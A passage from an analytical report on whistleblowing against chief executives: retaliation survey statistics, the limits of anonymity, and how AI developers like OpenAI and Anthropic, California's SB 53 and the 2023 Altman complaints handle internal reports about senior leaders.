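
The main reason to expect companies to do worse is that their investigators are usually less independent. Fine says that the central office investigates without input or direction from the department. Its investigators don't depend on the accused for their pay, and Congress can ask what happened to a complaint. A compliance officer who receives a tip about the chief executive usually has none of these protections. If a relatively independent office investigates only a fifth of complaints about senior people, a company might investigate a smaller share.

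Service inspectors handled most of the investigations, which weakens that argument because their position is closer to that of a company's own staff. The central office has also had trouble getting evidence. In 2021 it reported that the Army's former top lawyer had repeatedly resisted providing evidence for its review of a decision not to prosecute a sexual assault suspect. It reported no interference in fiscal 2025, but even independent inspectors can do only so much without enough staff. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that inspectors general across Cabinet departments were completing fewer audits and investigations as their workforces shrank.

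There is also good reason to expect companies to investigate a larger share of tips. Anyone can contact the hotline, and some callers have only a grudge or a misunderstanding. A tip to a company's audit committee is more likely to come from an employee who saw what they are reporting. This difference is probably smaller than one might infer from the 13,000 hotline contacts, since the table includes only complaints that allege misconduct by a senior official.

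The definition of an investigation matters more, because inspectors assess every complaint before deciding whether to investigate it. A company that counted these assessments as investigations could claim an investigation rate of 100%. The 18% rate for 2017 therefore understates the share of complaints that inspectors looked at, although an initial assessment is unlikely to uncover misconduct that the accused has hidden well.

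Some of these differences would raise a company's investigation rate and others would lower it, by unknown amounts, so the department's rate can't simply be applied to companies. The share of all complaints that ended in a finding is a better benchmark, because it doesn't depend on what counts as an investigation. It ranged from 6% to 12% over the eleven years. A company's share might be above that range if its directors received well-documented tips from insiders, or below it if the company left the decision to the chief executive's subordinates.

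The Central Command case took up 30 investigators and left the inspectors' office with few for anyone else. Companies also have an advantage the inspectors lacked, because a board with a similar allegation against its chief executive could hire an outside law firm within days. A shortage of staff would therefore be a poor excuse for ignoring the allegation.

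## Whether reporting a senior person brings more retaliation

An outside law firm can do little about a chief executive if witnesses won't talk, and many fear for their jobs. Employee surveys suggest this fear is reasonable. People who report top managers are about twice as likely to say they suffered retaliation as people who report ordinary colleagues, and the ratio was higher in one survey. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one US organisation's surveys, which record what people believe happened to them after they reported.

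### What counts as retaliation

That organisation is the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a membership body for compliance professionals. *Spotlight on ECI Research* defines retaliation as an "inappropriate negative action or behavior" against an employee for reporting misconduct. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, defines it more narrowly, as an employer taking "a materially adverse action" because someone has done, or may do, something those laws protect.

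ECI's *Retaliation in the Workplace* (2019), a paper by a working group of ECI members, lists examples of retaliation that range from dismissal and demotion to rolled eyes, crossed arms and a forgotten invitation to lunch. A survey that counts all of these will find far more retaliation than one that counts only lost jobs and pay.

Under either definition, the harm must result from the report, and employees often can't tell whether it does. Someone whose bonus shrinks after a report may have suffered retaliation or may just have had a bad year. IR Magazine's *Retaliation against employees who report corporate misconduct on the rise* (2012) noted that survey rates can include an "errant perception", such as missing a promotion that the person would not have received anyway. Employees can also miss real retaliation, since a manager who drops someone from a promotion list for reporting has no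 reason to tell them.

Retaliation figures vary widely depending on whether they count people who say they suffered it, allegations filed, or confirmed cases. In a 2013 survey by the Ethics Resource Center (ERC, now ECI's research arm), 21% of people who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation for it (*National Business Ethics Survey of the U.S. Workforce*, 2014). In NAVEX's 2025 data, 1.2% of reports alleged retaliation, and investigators upheld 16% of those allegations. At these rates, 210 of every 1,000 reporters surveyed would say they had suffered retaliation, while a log of 1,000 reports would contain about 12 allegations of it and two confirmed cases. A company that publishes only its confirmed cases can therefore make retaliation look very rare.

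The 16% is also far below the 44% of allegations that the median organisation in NAVEX's data substantiates. Companies may be reluctant to find against themselves, but that is probably not the only reason, because the US defence inspectors' figures had a similar gap.

### Retaliation by the rank of the accused

ECI's *Interpersonal Misconduct in the Workplace* (2018), which uses a December 2017 survey of more than 5,000 US employees, gives the largest estimate of the effect of rank. People who reported a senior leader for abusive behaviour, sexual harassment or discrimination were on average 2.6 times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who reported a non-manager. Between 66% and 74% of people who reported a senior leader suffered retaliation, depending on the type of misconduct. Dividing the average of those rates by 2.6 gives about 27% for people who reported a non-manager.

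These rates come from far fewer than 5,000 people. About 12% of employees, or some 600, had seen sexual harassment. It is unclear how many of them reported it. ECI writes in its text that about two thirds of witnesses report mistreatment, but the panel alongside gives a reporting rate of 30% for sexual harassment. If a quarter of the reports were about senior leaders, the rate for that group would come from roughly 45 to 100 people and have a margin of error of about 9 to 14 percentage points. That is large, but much smaller than the gap between 27% and 70%.

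The 2013 survey covered misconduct of every kind, and its sample was 6,420 employees of for-profit companies. The Ethics Research Center's *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015), which the same center published under a slightly different name, gives the results by the rank of the accused:

| Rank of the accused | Witnesses who reported | Reporters who suffered retaliation | Reporters who went to a government body |
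|---|---|---|---|
| Non-management | 67% | 18% | 8% |
| Supervisor | 62% | 30% | 12% |
| Middle management | 59% | 35% | 15% |
| Top management | 59% | 37% | 17% |

Retaliation was about twice as common after reports about top management as after reports about non-managers. Most of that increase is between non-managers and supervisors, and the rate is only seven percentage points higher for top management than for supervisors. Whether the accused has any authority seems to matter more than how much they have. However, the survey included companies with as few as two employees, so "top management" is as broad a category as ACFE's "owner/executive".

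Unlike Gallup's survey, the table also shows how the accused's rank affects reporting. Witnesses were eight percentage points less likely to report a top manager than a non-manager, a much smaller drop than in the earlier worked example. Many witnesses may be willing to accept the higher risk of retaliation, or the people who see top managers misbehave may often be managers themselves, who tend to report more readily.

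These retaliation rates are useful for comparing ranks, but they shouldn't be compared with the overall rate of 21%. They concern a specific incident, and asking about retaliation this way seems to produce higher rates. When ERC split the rates by how many people took part in the misconduct, the lowest of the three was 22%, so the three rates can't average 21%.

For a tip about fraud or safety, the 2013 ratio of about two is a better guide than 2.6, which covers only mistreatment. A person who reports mistreatment may well be the victim, and therefore easy for the accused to identify.

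### Whether rank itself causes the difference

Misconduct by senior people may differ in other ways that provoke retaliation. In the 2013 survey, the retaliation rate was 20% after reports of a single incident and 32% after reports of ongoing misconduct. If all misconduct by top managers were ongoing and all misconduct by non-managers were a single incident, frequency would account for 12 points of the 19-point gap between the two groups. The real pattern can't be that extreme, so frequency probably explains much less.

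How widespread the misconduct was could likewise account for at most 11 points of the gap, because the rate was 22% when one person was responsible and 33% when the misconduct was company-wide. Together, the two factors could explain the whole gap only if nearly every case fitted the extreme pattern.

The type of company is a more serious alternative explanation. ERC looked for six marks of an effective ethics programme. At companies with all six, 4% of reporters suffered retaliation, compared with 53% at companies where employees saw none or were unsure. Top managers may misbehave mostly at badly run companies, and those companies may punish anyone who reports anything. Reports about top managers would then often lead to retaliation even if the accused person's rank made no difference.

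The contrast between 4% and 53% is partly circular, because one of the six marks is that employees can question management without fear, and people who have just suffered for reporting are unlikely to agree that they can. A better test would compare reports about senior and junior people within the same company, but a national survey usually includes too few people from any one employer.

Some evidence from a very different setting suggests that authority does matter. Farris, Schell and colleagues (*Perceived Retaliation Against Military Sexual Assault Victims*, 2021) studied US service women, accounting for whom each woman had told about the assault. Women were more likely to perceive professional retaliation when the perpetrator had authority over them in the chain of command. Social retaliation, such as shunning, was linked instead to assaults by several people, by people the victim knew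 and by other members of the military. This is consistent with bosses retaliating more because they control careers.

The surveys of reporters probably understate the risk for a typical witness. If the people who expected the worst kept quiet, the 37% figure comes only from those who felt safe enough to report a top manager or were unusually determined. Farris and colleagues warn of a similar problem with studies that measure retaliation only among women who filed a full official report. These studies miss women who didn't file one because retaliation had already scared them off.

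### The reporter's own rank

*The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (ECI, 2021) gives retaliation rates by "management level" of 92% for top managers and 45% for non-managers. ECI explains that the levels are those of the employees who answered, so 92% is the rate among top managers who reported somebody of any rank, not among people who reported a top manager. The same rows show how often each group felt pressure to break the rules, which makes sense only if the levels describe respondents.

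The pattern is also unstable. In 2013, the reporter's own rank made little difference, with retaliation rates of 22% for senior leaders, 17% for middle managers, 24% for supervisors and 22% for non-managers.

Organisational upheaval during the COVID-19 pandemic explains little of the gap in 2020. ECI found a retaliation rate of 86% among people whose organisation had gone through a major change and 54% among the rest. Such changes affected 63% of top managers and 40% of non-managers. From these figures, the expected retaliation rates are about 74% for top managers and 67% for non-managers, a gap of seven points. The actual gap was 47 points.

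Senior leaders who report misconduct may suffer worse retaliation even when they don't suffer it more often. In 2013, 52% of the senior leaders who experienced retaliation said their employer had relocated or reassigned them, compared with 26% of non-managers. For demotion, the figures were 39% and 16%. Harassment at home showed the largest gap, with 52% of senior leaders describing it compared with 9% of non-managers.

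This matters for tips about a chief executive because many of the witnesses are senior themselves. But the figures for senior leaders probably come from few people, and the rates of extreme retaliation fluctuate a lot. *The Whistleblower Retaliation Epidemic* (Mont, 2012) reported that nearly a third of those who suffered retaliation in an earlier ERC survey described physical attacks. In 2013, only 16% described physical harm to themselves or their property.

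A more recent survey by the accounting firm EY has the same limitation as ECI's table, because it gives the respondent's rank, not that of the accused. According to Ridley, writing for Reuters, four in ten board members said they had either faced retaliation themselves or witnessed consequences for someone else who reported misconduct, a figure that combines victims with onlookers.

Academic research has also concentrated on the reporter's power. Rehg, Miceli and colleagues surveyed military and civilian employees of a large US base for *Antecedents and outcomes of retaliation against whistleblowers* (2008). Men were significantly more likely to suffer retaliation if they had little power or lacked support from others. For women, the significant factors were a lack of support, how serious the wrongdoing was, and whether it directly affected the woman who reported it.

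Other studies offer mixed evidence on how much power matters. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) note in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* that a Norwegian study of public employees found little support for a model based on power.

How a reporter phrases an objection might also matter. Whistleblower Network News' *Research Points to Gender Disparities in Whistleblower Retaliation* describes research by Kundro and Rothbard on reactions to an objector named either Kate or Kevin. When the objector expressed concern for the company's interests, retaliation against women and people of average power fell to the level everyone else faced. A finance director could easily describe a tip about a chief executive that way, but the chief executive might not be persuaded.

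Sumanth, Mayer and Kay (2011), in *Why good guys finish last*, say that researchers mostly explain retaliation by differences in power and by how much one person depends on the other for resources. If that is right, neither person's rank is enough by itself to predict retaliation. A finance director has much more power than a clerk, but also depends directly on the chief executive for pay and promotion. The clerk is easier to fire, but the chief executive may not know who the clerk is. A table showing retaliation by the ranks of both the reporter and the accused would help to separate these effects, but neither ERC nor ECI includes one in these reports.

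### Why the US rate jumped to 79%

ECI's headline rate for the US has changed so much that anyone quoting it should also say how ECI measured it:

| Survey year | Retaliation rate | Question | How people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 21% | General | Phone and online |
| 2017 | 44% | General | Online only |
| 2020 | 79% | General, with new answer options | Online only |
| 2020 | 71% | About specific types of misconduct | Online only |
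| 2022 | 53% | About specific types of misconduct | Online only |

The switch to online surveys may explain some of the rise between 2013 and 2017. In 2013, ERC gave phone and online respondents equal weight because the two groups tended to answer differently. An online-only survey could therefore produce a different rate even if workplaces had not changed.

The new answer options probably account for much of the jump to 79%. In 2017, people answered yes or no. In 2020, they could say that they suffered retaliation after every report, after some reports or never, and ECI counted the first two answers together. Someone who suffered retaliation after only one of several reports was therefore more likely to be counted in 2020. If each report carried an independent 44% risk of retaliation, someone who made two reports would have a 69% chance of suffering it at least once, and someone who made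 three would have an 82% chance. So the rate could have risen from 44% to 79% with no increase in the risk per report.

Skip Lowney, a researcher at ECI, also gave the new question as his first explanation for the increase. He added that employees now recognise retaliation more readily, and that behaviour that would have been acceptable five years earlier no longer is. If he is right, the rate can rise without managers behaving any worse.

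Careless answers may have inflated the 2020 rate too. In 2013, 69% of people who suffered retaliation said their supervisor had ignored them or treated them differently, while 16% described physical harm to themselves or their property. In 2020, the US figures were 23% for the supervisor's behaviour and 19% for damage to property. Bosses and colleagues are unlikely to damage property almost as often as supervisors ignore people or treat them differently, but people who click through an online survey without reading it would produce similar figures for both.

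The 2020 survey alone has produced several US retaliation rates. The 79% covers only people at for-profit companies, and ECI's *Stat of the Week* (2022) gives 82%. The 71% comes from ECI's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023), which compares it with 53% in the next survey. That later survey had 75,495 respondents in 42 countries, and the median country had a retaliation rate of 46%.

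The 2.6 ratio can't simply be applied to these newer rates. If 40% of people who reported non-managers suffered retaliation, multiplying by 2.6 would give an impossible 104% for those who reported senior leaders. The ratio has to shrink as the retaliation rate for reporting non-managers rises.

### Whether hotlines bring more retaliation

An ECI report from 2012 found that 17% of people who first told their supervisor suffered retaliation, compared with 27% of those who first went to higher management and 40% of those who first used a hotline. These figures seem to come from the 2011 survey, which covered nearly 4,700 US employees according to O'Neill and Jones in *Increasing Levels of Workplace Retaliation Reported in National Survey*.

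One explanation ECI offers is that supervisors resent employees who have "gone around" them. Another is that people choose the hotline when a case is already dangerous, such as when their supervisor is the culprit. If so, using the hotline might not add any risk.

The 2013 rates allow a rough test of the second explanation. Retaliation followed 18% of reports about non-managers and, on average, about 34% of reports about the three higher ranks. If 20% of the people who first told a supervisor were accusing someone in those ranks, compared with 70% of those who first used the hotline, the expected retaliation rates would be about 21% and 29%. The rank of the accused would explain eight points of the 23-point gap between the two channels. Even if every hotline report accused top management and every report to a supervisor accused a non-manager, rank would explain only 19 points.

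Rank probably explains only part of the gap. The seriousness of the case could explain more, since Rehg and colleagues linked serious wrongdoing to retaliation, although only for women. We can't separate this from any effect of the hotline itself using the published rates.

Pressure on hotline users seems to be common. According to Ridley, 54% of those who had used a hotline in EY's survey of 5,464 people in 53 countries and territories said they had felt pressure not to. Without a similar figure for people who told a supervisor, we can't tell whether hotline users face more pressure.

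ECI also found that 12% of people who reported to one place suffered retaliation, compared with 80% of those who reported to six. This is even weaker evidence that telling more people is dangerous, because the retaliation may cause the extra reports. Someone whose boss punishes them after a first report has good reason to contact human resources, the legal department and the board.

Vandekerckhove and Phillips's analysis of 868 cases from a UK advice line for whistleblowers supports this explanation. People generally raised a concern inside the organisation two or three times before going outside, if they went outside at all, and they tended to look for a more independent recipient each time. The number of recipients therefore partly reflects how badly the earlier ones responded. But people who call an advice line may be having more trouble than most, so ordinary cases may involve fewer attempts.

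Reporting first to a manager involved in the wrongdoing can lead to quick dismissal. Vandekerckhove and Phillips also describe a study by Dworkin and Baucus of 33 legal cases in which employers had fired whistleblowers. Most of the internal reporters had gone directly to managers involved in the wrongdoing. Employers tended to fire internal reporters immediately, while external reporters tended to keep their jobs a while longer. Because the study included only people who were fired, it can't show which route is safer overall. The meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) can't show which route is more effective, because its evidence on effectiveness came entirely from external cases.

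### What anonymity can protect

Anonymity protects a reporter only if the accused can't guess who it was. An anonymous tip about a supervisor's false expense claims reveals little about the reporter if 200 people could have seen them. But if only three people heard a chief executive order a false accounting entry, the executive has only three people to suspect.

Suppose a top manager would punish a known reporter 37% of the time, as in the 2013 survey. If the report is anonymous and the manager picks one of three suspects at random, the reporter's risk falls to about 12%, but the two colleagues who said nothing face the same risk. With 20 suspects, the risk is below 2% each. In this example, anonymity spreads the risk among everyone who knew the facts without reducing the total. In reality, the manager may remember who objected at the time, or may decide to get rid of all three.

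The details that make a tip convincing also make the reporter easier to identify. A date, a quotation or a copied document can help overcome doubts about an anonymous source, but it also shows who was present or had access. The investigation may narrow the list of possible reporters further, because when investigators ask for a particular contract, the executive can infer what the tip was about.

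Many reporters have also revealed themselves before they contact a hotline. In the 2013 survey, 82% of reporters told their supervisor at some point. An accountant who objects to a false entry in a meeting and files an anonymous report a week later will be the obvious suspect.

A secondhand report protects the person who files it more than it protects the original witness. The executive may not suspect a colleague who wasn't in the room, but will still suspect the people who were. Farris and colleagues found some risk of retaliation even among women who had told nobody about being assaulted.

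Some employees doubt that companies can keep their names secret. In ECI's 2020 survey, 32% of non-managers did not trust that a report would stay anonymous, and 29% did not trust that it would stay confidential. An anonymous reporter who suffers retaliation may also find it harder to prove, because they would have to show that the boss had guessed who they were.

Anonymity may still help by delaying retaliation. Most retaliation happens within three weeks of a report, according to ECI, while the median organisation in NAVEX's data takes 28 days to close a case, so retaliation is likely to begin before the investigation ends. If an executive spends those weeks trying to work out who the reporter is, independent directors have more time to secure the records and stop the executive from making decisions about the likely witnesses' jobs.

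## What is known about internal reporting at AI developers

Independent directors can act on a report about the chief executive only if someone tells them about it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, such a report could reach the directors, but neither company has publicly promised that independent directors would get it before management does. Neither company publishes how many reports it receives, investigates or substantiates, so outsiders can't calculate what share are investigated or substantiated.

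| Company | Public reporting policy | Who receives reports | Anonymous reports | Published counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or a hotline | Yes | None |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety policy | The officer responsible for that policy, or another executive | Yes | None |
| Google DeepMind | Only its parent's general code of conduct | Managers, HR, compliance staff or a helpline | Yes | None on AI safety |
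| Meta | Only a general code of conduct | Managers, HR, compliance staff or a helpline | Yes | None on AI safety |
| Microsoft | Only a general code of conduct | Managers, HR, compliance staff or a helpline | Yes | None on AI safety |
| xAI | No | Not public | Not public | None |

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns, has compared six developers: the five named above besides Microsoft, plus the French company Mistral. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI found that four of the six had published no policy or only fragments of one. It also noted that Anthropic would be the first AI company to release figures on the use and outcomes of its channel, if it chose to do so. Anthropic had given some information about usage to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but only informally.

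Larger companies have occasionally released figures on other kinds of misconduct. In October 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the company had dismissed 48 people for sexual harassment in two years, 13 of them senior managers or above. But he didn't say how many complaints Google had received, so the 13 could be most of the senior people accused or only a few.

### How OpenAI handles a report

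The policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January lets employees and contractors report misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, for example through fraud, harassment or retaliation. An AI safety concern is a good-faith belief that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Staff can report either anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the Compliance team manages.

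OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. An investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved, then discusses the findings with HR and agrees on any discipline with "the appropriate manager". The reporter gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances.

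This process is sensible for a report about an engineer, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it would work for one about the chief executive. The chief executive answers only to the board, and all four investigating teams belong to the company the chief executive runs. The conflict check could send the case elsewhere, but OpenAI doesn't say where. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify the board's audit committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.

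OpenAI's earlier *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was firmer than the 2026 version on two points. It described a process for escalating certain categories of concern "directly to the Audit Committee", and it prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters. That ban doesn't appear in the main text of the 2026 policy, where the company instead assures reporters that it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify them, though an executive could still guess who they are.

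### Why the label on a safety report matters

OpenAI handles safety concerns differently. Compliance reviews them with technical experts to check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. It can escalate a concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

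Suppose a researcher reports that the chief executive approved a model's release despite a failed safety test. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern. Compliance might close the review after finding that the chief executive knew about the test and was entitled to make the decision. But OpenAI also counts *intentional* violations of its safety policies as misconduct, which an investigator would examine. The same event could get a formal investigation or none, depending on what the person who opens the report thinks the chief executive intended, and the researcher would rarely have proof of intent when filing it.

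OpenAI has a reasonable argument for separating safety concerns from accusations. Researchers often disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe enough, and treating every disagreement as an accusation would discourage them from talking. The separation works less well when the complaint is that the person with authority to decide did so dishonestly. It also affects any future statistics, because under OpenAI's definition the investigation rate for safety concerns is zero, however carefully Compliance reviews them.

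### How Anthropic handles a report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the July 2026 version, the company promises to promptly investigate reports that it may have broken those rules, correct any violations it substantiates and document its findings. Staff can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, or to at least one executive who doesn't answer to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

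Anthropic has strengthened that last rule. AIWI reported that under the version Anthropic published in December 2025, complaints about the officer went to the company's president, who is the chief executive's sister. Anthropic's change log (2023) records a further update in March 2026 that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation.

The scaling policy has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive. An employee could still choose a recipient other than the officer, but that recipient might also work for the chief executive. Even the rule for reports about the officer doesn't require the board member to be independent, and the chief executive sits on the board.

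Anthropic promises its board quarterly updates on reports of non-compliance, "whether substantiated or not", which should make it harder for managers to close a case without the directors hearing of it. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, and it may also tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer assesses whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. That reviewer could compare the number of reports received with the number investigated, and publishing both would give outsiders their first investigation rate for an AI developer.

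Anthropic's promise to investigate covers only its scaling policy. AIWI noted in December that other policies, which were not public at the time, dealt with other violations of law and misconduct. The promise would cover an allegation that the chief executive had hidden a breach of the safety rules, but not one about harassment or falsified financial accounts. Anthropic also lists an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions, but neither suits an accusation against a senior person.

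### What outside ratings cover

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asks them about their reporting policies. In its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to its public policy, xAI and Anthropic said they had policies that weren't public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic published its partial policy a month later.

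xAI's reason for keeping its policy private, recorded in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), was that it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy also mostly concerns its own staff. The questionnaire also asked who has primary responsibility for the reporting function, with the board or audit committee, executive management, and compliance or legal staff among the possible answers. For a report about the chief executive, this is probably the most important question on the form.

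These ratings rely on what companies write about themselves, and AIWI says its comparison covers only transparency, not the quality of a policy or a company's record of retaliation. AIWI also campaigns for companies to publish their policies, so it isn't a neutral judge, but some of the criticisms can be checked against the documents. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company if the whistleblower sued. Under OpenAI's 2026 policy, Compliance manages the hotline, but people can still report to Legal.

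A policy may also protect staff less than it appears to. AIWI warns that staff can't enforce an internal policy unless it explicitly gives them that right and their employment contract doesn't disclaim it. Most US technology companies employ people "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason.

### Whether staff know about the channels

AIWI has surveyed employees of leading AI developers. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Of the respondents, 55% worked at a company that claims to have a reporting policy but didn't know the policy existed. The vast majority had received no training on it. More than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and about half had little confidence that they could judge whether a risk was serious.

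Those percentages could be far from the true figures for AI developers as a whole. AIWI distributed the survey partly through its own network, which may have attracted people who were already worried about their employer. The sample may also be small. All of the respondents had little or no confidence that the government would understand a concern or act on it, which would be unusual in a large survey. If there were 20 respondents, the 55% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, even if AIWI had picked them at random. Companies have also published more since the survey, so awareness may have improved.

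Koch said that staff at one company, which he didn't name, seemed confused about whether they were allowed to take a concern to the board. That confusion bears directly on reports about a chief executive. A route to the board is of little use to employees who think they might be fired for using it. Koch paraphrased another respondent as expecting subtle, indirect consequences for using official channels, rather than dismissal.

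A larger survey by AIWI and Coventry University could give better answers. They have been recruiting staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, Meta and xAI, and ask about awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and disclosure channels. They plan a report, but it won't compare companies.

AIWI has also collected 22 cases of insiders at AI and large technology companies who spoke out, choosing them from more than 70. AIWI found that all six insiders who gave their names had tried internal channels before going outside. The other 16 cases became public through anonymous disclosures to journalists, six of them about OpenAI and five about xAI. Such a collection would rarely include concerns that companies resolved quietly, and AIWI didn't ask the companies for their side.

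Some of the cases show why AI staff might hesitate to report senior executives. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked about $2 million in shares, or 85% of his family's net worth, by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Anonymous sources said that OpenAI's security team had used a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and email to work out who could have leaked information to the press. An employee deciding whether to report the chief executive may wonder whether the company would also try to identify people who use the hotline.

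Kokotajlo also signed a public letter in June 2024 in which current and former employees asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with their boards, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members and safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline was about two months old, and reports to it went to the company's own compliance staff.

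### What California's SB 53 requires

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The requirement covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AIWI describes the act as the first US state law with protections for AI whistleblowers.

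The channel must accept reports that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

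When a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, SB 53 exempts the company from its duty to share the report with that person. This goes beyond what the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires, but SB 53 doesn't forbid anyone from telling the accused. The other officers still receive the report, and most of them answer to the chief executive. SB 53 also doesn't say who should investigate.

SB 53 defines a "covered employee" narrowly, as one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who sees the chief executive conceal a dangerous test result would qualify, but an assistant who sees the same thing probably wouldn't. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) pointed out that California's Labor Code already protected employees of any kind who reported lawbreaking to a government agency or inside the company.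 SB 53 therefore matters most when the reported danger doesn't involve breaking any other law.

OpenAI and Anthropic both refer to SB 53 in their documents, but neither fully explains how the required channel works. OpenAI tells staff that they can report violations to California's attorney general. It promises to follow up on safety concerns raised anonymously and to say when the review has ended, but its published policy doesn't mention monthly updates. Anthropic describes an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its voluntary scaling policy, but uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the Act. Either company may have internal procedures that fill these gaps.

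The first official figures are due in 2027, when the Act requires the attorney general to start publishing anonymised, combined information each year about covered employees' reports. The figures will cover reports that reach the attorney general, not those that stay inside a company. A low number could mean that companies are resolving concerns well or that staff are too afraid to raise them.

### Federal and European rules

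By default, no federal law protects private-sector employees in the US from retaliation for whistleblowing, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Some industries have their own whistleblower laws, such as the one for railway workers. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create similar protection for AI staff.

Federal rewards may draw some reports away from companies. A Department of Justice pilot programme rewards whistleblowers only for information that the department doesn't already have. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, concludes that employees have a reason to go to the department without telling their employer first. A company gets credit for reporting its own misconduct only if it does so before the department finds out, so a board that learns of a possible crime by its chief executive has a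 reason to act quickly.

European law goes further on internal channels. The EU's whistleblowing directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Koch said in 2025 that the directive would cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026. OpenAI's stated deadlines of two business days and 30 days are shorter than the directive's. For EU purposes, OpenAI names its Compliance team as the impartial function that oversees reports. This may be adequate for most reports, but not necessarily for one about the chief executive.

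### The 2023 complaints about Sam Altman

OpenAI had no anonymous hotline when some of its most senior people complained about its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the autumn of 2023. Most of what the public knows about those complaints comes from later testimony and interviews. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist and a director, testified in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo at their request. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

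Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email. He withheld it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most of the supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of her accounts with the other people involved. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that two executives had described their experiences with Altman to the board. Murati's lawyer denied that she had approached the board to get Altman fired.

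On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Many may have admired his leadership, and many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

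A full investigation began only after Altman's dismissal, when the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, security or finances. It also found that the old board had dismissed Altman without a full inquiry or a chance to respond.

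OpenAI treated WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct didn't require dismissal as vindication, and the new directors expressed full confidence in him. Altman welcomed the outcome but acknowledged that he should have handled a dispute with a former director with more grace. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't tell whether WilmerHale substantiated the memo's specific allegations. Some of them could be true even if his conduct didn't require dismissal.

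Sutskever and Murati, the executives most closely associated with the complaints, both left OpenAI within a year of Altman's removal. Sutskever said publicly within days that he regretted his role, and he signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He lost his board seat and left the company in May 2024. Murati, whom the board had briefly made interim chief executive, left that September. Both later founded AI companies. Their departures don't establish retaliation, since people leave AI companies for many reasons.

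The case is unusual because the main person who reported concerns was himself a director and could write directly to the independent directors. It is also only partly documented. "The OpenAI Files", a compilation by two watchdog groups of concerns about the company's leadership, drew on legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters (Fortune, 2025).

The review led OpenAI to announce an anonymous hotline in March 2024 as one of its governance reforms. According to OpenAI (2026), the Integrity Line launched that April.

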